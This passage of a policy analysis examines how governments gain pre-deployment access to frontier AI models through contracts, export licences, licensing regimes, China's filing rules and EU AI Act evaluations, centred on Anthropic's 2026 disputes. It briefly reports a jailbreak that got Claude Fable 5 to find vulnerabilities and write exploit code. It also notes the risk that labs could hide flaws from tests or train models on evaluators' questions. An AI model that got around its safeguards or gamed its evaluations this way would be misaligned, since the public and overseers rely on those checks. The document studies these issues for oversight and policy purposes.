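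The White House budget office also uses "pre-deployment" to mean before an agency puts a system to use. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 directs agencies to do pre-deployment testing of high-impact AI, such as systems that help decide who receives a benefit. The companion memorandum, M-25-22, directs them to include continuing testing and monitoring in their contracts. Both memoranda apply to agencies, so they affect AI labs only through the terms of government contracts.

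European public bodies have similar tools. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model clauses for buying AI, which it revised in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary and provide for audits of the system supplied. British guidance on AI procurement deals mostly with what buyers should ask about a supplier's system and about the use of AI in writing bids. None of these American, British or European texts gives a buyer the right to test a model because its developer is about to release it.

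### How much a lab needs the sale

How much access a government can secure through a testing clause depends on how much the lab wants the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement in July 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. In February 2026, Anthropic said its revenue was running at $14 billion a year. One of the largest public AI contracts was therefore worth about 0.7 per cent of the company's annual revenue, roughly a quarter of the EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover.

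Labs have much more revenue at stake indirectly, because many of their private customers also work for the government. Anthropic told the court that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". This was a litigant's worst-case estimate, but the government did not rebut it. A large lab therefore risks little from a term in one agency's contract, but could lose a great deal under a rule that applied to every government contractor.

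Testing the models the government buys may also reveal little about the versions available to the public. The Department of War uses Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security customers that has weaker monitoring and fewer restrictions on use than the commercial version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Testing only Claude Gov would not have shown whether the commercial version's safeguards worked.

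Agencies can also depend on labs, and an agency that has built its work around one model harms itself by terminating the contract. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that the Department of War has an agreement with eight vendors for its classified systems, which keeps it from being locked in to one. This strengthens the department's position against any single lab, but a lab that leaves the agreement is also no longer part of the testing.

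### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute over how the military could use Claude tested this balance. Anthropic's terms for the Department had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the Department's AI contracts include such a term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for such work. It also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

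On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

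On 3 March Hegseth issued formal designations against Anthropic under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the Department exclude a supplier from its national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, lets agencies exclude risky suppliers. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

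| | Section 3252 and the public orders | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Judgment | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Appeal | Government expected to appeal, as of August | Anthropic's request for a rehearing still undecided on 20 November |

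The interim rulings conflicted partly because the judges weighed the harm differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin restored the situation that existed before 27 February but did not require the Department to use Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the appeals court in Washington weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a war. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and agreed to hear the case quickly.

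Lin's judgment of 27 August rested on several independent grounds. One was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. In the Department's only risk analysis, a four-page memo, an official complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without the public criticism, and it could not. The Department had accepted similar restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo told the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

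She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first. It could have corrected a basic mistake in the memo, the assumption that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the Department's systems, and the government no longer disputed this.

Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, which does not describe a supplier that argues openly about contract terms. Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, though the law requires it, and the wrong official had assessed the risk. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers had already told Lin that the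 formal designation was much narrower and left contractors free to use Claude for work outside the Department.

Four weeks later the appeals court reached the opposite result under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had stayed within his powers under the statute and the Constitution (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statutes' wording may explain part of the difference, since section 3252 refers to sabotage by "an adversary" and section 4713 to sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

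Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment in San Francisco. The government's earlier appeal against her interim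 ruling was already on hold until the Washington court decided.

### What the dispute shows about purchasing as leverage

Anthropic refused the contract term despite the threat and a possible loss of billions of dollars. But it regarded the two restrictions as essential to its founding purpose. Labs have not objected to testing on such grounds, and they already give models to CAISI voluntarily. The case proves that a lab can refuse a demand its own government makes as a customer, but it is weak evidence of how often labs would refuse a test.

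The government also found it hard to stop using Anthropic's models. Trump's order gave the Department six months to phase Claude out. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, officials discussed working with the company on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A lab has little reason to fear that the government will end its contract over a missed test if its model is clearly better than its rivals' at something the government needs.

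Lin did not question the Department's freedom to choose its suppliers. An agency should therefore be fairly safe legally if it declines to buy from a lab because the lab rejects a testing clause, particularly if the clause states this consequence in advance and the agency gives notice before applying it. That freedom did not cover Hegseth's attempt to control whom his contractors dealt with outside their government work. A government would probably need legislation to make all its contractors avoid untested models in their other work too.

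Section 4713 may give agencies more leverage. CCIA, a technology industry association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the ruling stands, an agency might try to exclude a lab that withheld a model from evaluators, arguing that it could not trust a model it had not examined. Neither court considered that argument. Even if the exclusion succeeded, it would only keep the model out of government systems.

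The parties never disputed the testing itself. Before the Department puts any new Claude model into operational use, it and outside cloud companies run security tests and independent evaluations, which Anthropic neither performs nor supervises. The government did argue that a lab could hide a flaw too well for tests to find, but it offered no evidence that its own tests were inadequate. The Department has this strong access because it controls its own computers, and a model that has not passed does not go on them. It has no such control over Anthropic's other customers, although the export restrictions that the government placed on the company's models in June did affect some of them.

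## Access as a condition of a licence

A licence can give a government the same control over a whole market that the Department of War has over its own computers. If a lab must wait for a test to be completed before it releases a model, it loses a day of sales for each day of delay, whereas under an MoU a delay leaves the evaluator less time for testing.

This advantage disappears if the law deems a release approved unless the regulator objects within a fixed period, such as 30 days. A reluctant lab could then supply a connection that keeps failing until the deadline passes. A drafter can prevent this by starting the clock only when the evaluator confirms that its access works, and stopping it whenever the access fails. Labs also need protection from a slow regulator, especially one as small as CAISI. A right to ask a court to order the regulator to decide would help them without approving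 an untested model by default.

### Licensing a lab, a training run, a release or an export

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine "approval regulation", under which a company must show that a model is safe before it may proceed. They consider requiring approval to train a model, publish its weights, or offer access through an API, which lets customers' software use the model on the lab's servers. A government could also license the company itself or the export of its models.

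| What needs a licence | When the lab needs it | What it can secure for an evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Before it develops or sells frontier models | Inspections, records and notice of each new model | Closing a lab over one missed test may be too drastic to be credible |
| A training run | Before training starts | Early warning and tests of partly trained versions | There is no finished model to test |
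| A release | Before outsiders first use the model | A full test of the version the lab will sell | The lab can still use the model internally |
| An export | Before the model goes abroad or to a foreign national | Whatever the government demands in return for permission | Sales to the country's own citizens need no licence |

Existing licensing regimes combine several permissions. Mark and Scher point out that an American nuclear plant needs one licence to build and another to operate, and that the aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design separately from its production. An AI regime could similarly require one licence for the lab, so that the regulator knows which models exist, and another for each release. The release licence matters most for pre-deployment access because it applies when there is a finished model to test but before the lab earns money from it.

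### The letter of 12 June 2026

The US government used an export licence to similar effect in June 2026, but only after the model had gone on sale. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had then approved the release. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull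 AI models* (2026) relays an Axios report of the same claim, from a source who referred to the company as "we". The claim of approval therefore seems to come only from Anthropic's side. If it is true, the approval protected the company for less than a week.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what followed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. According to Axios' source, officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June, cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave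 it 90 minutes to withdraw both models.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to apply for a licence before making either model available in any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience and did not explain what the models had done to justify the order.

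Lutnick cited two legal grounds, set out in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
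- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented.

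Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. This included American citizens, even though the export restriction did not apply to them.

### The partial release and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, some of them much weaker than Fable 5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

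On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Quartz (2026) put the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

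He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. In return, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and fix them, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick kept the power to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments" (quoted in Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026).

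In July, Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls. When a member asked whether his bureau had analysed the risk itself, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the decision rested on a phone call but would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

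Kessler's answer may lead labs to share less with CAISI, because CAISI's findings could then lead to a ban. Anthropic instead promised more access, but it was trying to get its models back on sale.

### Does the export statute reach remote use?

Export law mainly covers sending things out of the country. It also covers "deemed exports", where someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but the model never leaves the servers. Most lawyers' doubts about the letter concern whether that exchange is an export.

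Commerce's past positions count against it. In a 2014 advisory opinion, its export bureau concluded that customers who use cloud software without downloading it do not receive an export of that software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the opinion with letting online software companies grow without treating every customer interaction as a potential export, but cautions that such opinions depend on their facts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the bureau explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

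Members of Congress seem to have thought Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in his office's statement *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026) that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" under existing law. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. A judge would probably ask why the House voted to grant this power if Commerce already had it, though one chamber's view in 2026 does not settle the meaning of a 2018 statute.

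Both of Lutnick's grounds have problems. The military intelligence rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries in two further groups (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, 2025). But Lutnick applied it to every foreign national. Officials must also review applications under the rule with a presumption of denial, which would have applied to a request to let a Canadian engineer in San Francisco work on Fable 5.

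Section 4817 (text on LegalFix) expressly allows Commerce to impose an interim control by informing a person that a licence is required, but only for technology that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes a public comment period. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed that process. Kessler's later testimony dealt with who must review an "is informed" letter, but did not establish that anyone had identified these models as an emerging technology before Lutnick sent one.

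Outside lawyers have largely had to construct the government's case themselves. Its best argument may concern the model's output. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyber attack. Rozenshtein considers it arguable that an answer helping someone build such a tool is itself controlled technology, which a foreign user plainly receives. He calls the overall legal framework "facially plausible", but says that a ban on all foreign access would require proof that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention any category of output.

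Commerce could also argue that access lets a rival copy the model by distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The comparison with object code weakens the argument, because the regulations do not treat the possibility of laborious reverse engineering as a release. The government has a much stronger argument about foreign employees who can handle the weights, since the weights are the technology itself.

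Courts may still side with the government, and Cremean (2026) argues that they will uphold agencies' decisions on exports. The 2018 Act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, so a challenger would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive because it is more careful to stop an export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it does not show that Congress granted this one.

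No court has decided the matter. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington to have the order cancelled, and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

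The power therefore worked better in practice than its legal basis suggests. A company facing criminal penalties and a deadline only hours away cannot safely wait for a judge to rule, and the government settled before one might have done so. Commerce could send a similar letter about the next model and probably get the same immediate result.

### What evaluators gained

Lutnick did not ask for a test in his June letter. Access came out of the negotiations, as part of what Anthropic offered to get the controls lifted. The company's public version of its promises is more specific than the three commitments in Lutnick's letter:

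- The government will get "expanded early access" to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the evaluators during testing.
- The company will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.

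Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of testing with the government. Evaluators gain mainly from the offer of staff and computing power, which addresses some of CAISI's practical limits. Anthropic did not specify the number of working days, the depth of access or who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify.

The commitments have stronger backing than the MoUs, because Lutnick said that breaking the commitments could bring back the licence requirement. But he did not specifically mention pre-release access. He decides whether a missed test would breach a duty to cooperate on "protocols", and a successor could interpret that duty differently. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so has an interest in the matter, notes that the commitments' full terms are undisclosed and that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing controls and no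 right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

A second shutdown would also be harder on the government than the first. Hospitals, banks and agencies may depend on a model that has been on sale for months. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in August that customers who could lose American models without notice would plan around the risk, and that some would adopt Chinese ones. Anthropic would know that officials might hesitate to risk these consequences over a late test.

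The threat seems to have influenced other labs. In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes as the first such request before a launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI complied, though Axios' source said the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order, so the letter does not fully explain its cooperation. Asked in July how the government could make the next lab come forward, Kessler said more bluntly that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not use the voluntary process.

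Foreign evaluators gained no access under the letter of 12 June. AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let AISI continue. An export licence is a poor basis for international testing because the host state decides which other governments may have access to the model.

### Designing approval before release

Many critics of the June letter wanted a licensing law to replace it. Rozenshtein argued that if the federal government intends to control whether models are available, Congress must supply standards and a process. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed days before the letter a power to block models that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks, with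 protection against political favouritism.

The five senators also called for a statutory framework. Their questions to the administration are a fair list of what the June process lacked: notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, protection of trade secrets, time limits, a standard for emergencies, a way to fix the problem, and an appeal. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates unacceptable risk.

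Requiring approval before release is attractive for dangerous models because nobody can recall a model's weights once a lab publishes them. Mark and Scher argue that regulators should require developers to make the case for a model's safety early, ideally before development begins. This also puts the burden of showing safety on the company that knows most about the model.

Mark and Scher take the objection about delay most seriously. They expect approval regulation to survive most constitutional challenges, but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law, since an agency could not claim so large a power under an existing one. Even a fast regulator has to trade speed against depth of testing. If 20 working days is a reasonable minimum for testing, every covered release needs about a month, including releases that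 would strengthen network defences. A statute could reserve the full period for large jumps in capability and give minor updates a few days.

Licensing could also entrench the largest labs. Anthropic said that in the month before Fable 5's launch, it had moved staff from across the company to double the number working on safeguards against hacking. A firm with 40 employees could not do that. Limiting the licence to frontier models would spare most small companies, but it would still burden a new company just as it caught up with the leaders.

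Industry or politicians can capture a regulator. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, and Amazon's report led to the shutdown. If a regulator adopted the scale as the test for a licence, the largest companies would have written the requirements for their own licences, although these firms know the subject best and have invited others to join.

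Events in June showed the risk that controls could be used against a company for political reasons. Hegseth celebrated the controls on Anthropic, which he was already fighting in court, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the government was not concerned with Anthropic alone. But a licensing authority whose head the president can dismiss would still be open to the suspicion of political motives.

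The hardest problem may be that the science of testing models is weak. Fable 5 had reportedly passed the government's tests, yet three days after launch the government judged it too dangerous for any foreigner to use. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says it is unsettled whether regulators should ask if a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or if it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could match the demonstration matters a great deal under the first standard but hardly at all under the second. Because measuring added risk requires up-to-date knowledge of every rival model, Hoefer expects agencies to drift toward the second standard, which is simpler and much broader.

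He also observes that no published rule links CAISI's findings to particular restrictions. Such a rule would be difficult to write. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that no lab can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a regulator that required that could not license any useful frontier model.

A legislature could avoid much of the scientific dispute by making the licence depend on access, as the FDA's inspection rule does, and leaving safety to a separate decision. The regulator could check whether the evaluator has had the agreed model for the agreed number of days without resolving any scientific disagreement. The dispute would return only if the regulator wanted to stop a release because of the test results.

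### China's filing and assessment rules

China already requires many AI services to go through a government process around launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC if their services have "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society. This wording is broad enough to cover most general chatbots.

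On paper, China's filing requirement is not quite a licence, because the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms that govern it let a provider file within ten working days of starting the service. The security assessment is due earlier. Under 2018 rules, the provider assesses itself or hires someone to do it, and submits the report before the new service goes online. In practice, the filing works much like an approval. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that CAC officials were themselves questioning companies' models, and that April the CAC told providers to display the name and filing number of the model behind each product. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year.

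The tests mostly concern what a model may say, and would not show whether it could plan an attack on a power grid. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of personal rights. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable.

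The Measures also leave gaps that matter for frontier models. Under article 2, they do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they exclude internal use and services sold only abroad. They may also exclude a lab that publishes a model's weights without running a service.

Article 19 is more useful to drafters in other countries. When the authorities inspect a service, the provider must cooperate, explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and its algorithm, and supply the technical and data support they need. The officials must keep what they learn confidential. Under article 21, if no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can warn a provider and order it to correct a breach, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. Neither article sets a minimum period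 of testing before launch, and the officials who enforce them answer to the same government that decides which opinions a model may express.

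## The European Union's statutory power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, tell its developer to restrict it, and fine a developer that refuses. A lab that sells in Europe must give this access even if it has signed no agreement. EU law does not require the lab to get approval before it releases a model, and it is much less clear that the lab must give the Commission access before then.

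### From an information request to a fine

The AI Act sets out the European Commission's powers in four articles: *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on measures and *Article 101* on fines. They apply to "providers", companies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models as having systemic risk.

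Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives of the member states. It needs one of two grounds:

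- It wants to check that the provider is complying with the Act, and the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after the Act's scientific panel has issued a formal warning, called a qualified alert.

The AI Office can use the systemic-risk ground without first requesting information, and the words "in particular" suggest that it need not wait for the panel. In an emergency it could therefore proceed almost directly to testing. To test the model, the Commission requests access, giving its reasons, a deadline and a warning of the fine for refusal.

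Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation in the EU. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A lab that refuses a test makes it harder for the Commission to require mitigation, because the Commission can use that power only after an evaluation. It can restrict or withdraw a model without one if it finds the step "necessary and appropriate", and it could argue that refusing a test is reason enough. The lab would probably reply that removing a product from the market is a last resort, and that the Commission has found nothing wrong with the model. The drafters could have avoided this argument by making refusal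 an express ground for restriction, as Congress did for drug factories that turn away inspectors.

The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, but only for intentional or negligent conduct. Article 101 applies the same ceiling to a breach of the Act, a failure to supply information, a refusal of access and a failure to carry out a measure. Lawfare gave a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, which does not match the Article. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

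Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", which in EU law usually means a sum that grows each day until a company complies. That would suit a continuing refusal better than a single fine. But the article does not expressly authorise such payments or set a rate for them, so a lab could dispute the Commission's power to impose them.

### What the 2026 regulation adds

The Act mentions access through an API and to source code, and otherwise leaves the details to the Commission. The Commission set them out in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

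Each access decision must now specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. Access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and evaluators may be able to inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and more if the evaluation requires it.

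By January 2026, no lab was known to have voluntarily given outsiders access this deep. The employee standard is especially useful to drafters because it does not need to be amended as the technology changes. If a lab's engineers work with a version that lacks refusal training, the Commission can ask for that version without the law having to define it.

The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. A connection that kept failing would break this rule, and the Commission could show this by measuring the connection against the minimum speed in the access decision, without having to prove bad faith.

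The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider that can read the evaluators' questions could train the next version of its model to answer them well. But logs also help a provider notice theft, and it could reasonably object to turning them off while outsiders handle its weights. The regulation gives the Commission the final decision, subject to review by the courts.

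The Commission can require only access that is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so it would have to explain why a particular test needed the weights. The regulation also sets no minimum period for testing. The deadline in an access decision sets only when the lab must open the model to evaluators, so the Commission would have to specify the length of the test in the conditions each time.

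The Commission can have outside experts carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It can choose them through a public call, from a standing list, by ordinary procurement or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with a model provider during at least the previous 12 months, when judging an expert's independence. The lab can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

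These criteria may be difficult to apply because Lawfare describes the supply of people qualified to assess frontier models as thin, and many of them learned the work by testing models for labs. A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically disqualify them, so the Commission can still appoint experienced people. The lab under evaluation may complain, however, that they have worked for a rival.

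### Stopping a release quickly

The Commission cannot impose a fine in time to stop an imminent launch. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The lab in the earlier example, which refused access ten days before its launch, would have released its model well before that period ended. The Commission could still fine the lab later, because it has five years to do so. Each formal step, including a request for access, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court proceedings.

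Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must have a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that appears sound on a first examination, and show urgency arising from a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

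A lab's failure to obey an access decision could count as the infringement. The risk of serious damage is harder to show, because the test the lab prevented might have provided the best evidence of it. The Commission could instead rely on the lab's own results, tests of similar models or the findings of another country's evaluators. The Commission would have an easier task if the regulation, like the American banking statute, also allowed a temporary order when missing information made the danger impossible to assess.

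The legal basis for interim measures could also be challenged. None of the four articles of the Act mentions them. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines. By contrast, EU legislators wrote interim measures into the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and into the EU's main competition regulation. A lab could argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power in an implementing act. The Commission could answer that it is only making early use of its existing power under Article 93 to restrict a model.

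The penalty for ignoring an interim order is also uncertain. Article 101 does not list disobeying such an order among the conduct that can be fined, so to impose a fine the Commission would have to treat it as a breach of the Act itself or of a measure under Article 93.

### Models that have not reached the EU market

The EU's rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the subject. A company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free. An early release to a few European partners would therefore probably count.

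The Act's definitions make it hard to argue that the powers apply before release. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On a literal reading, the AI Office therefore cannot evaluate a model until it is released.

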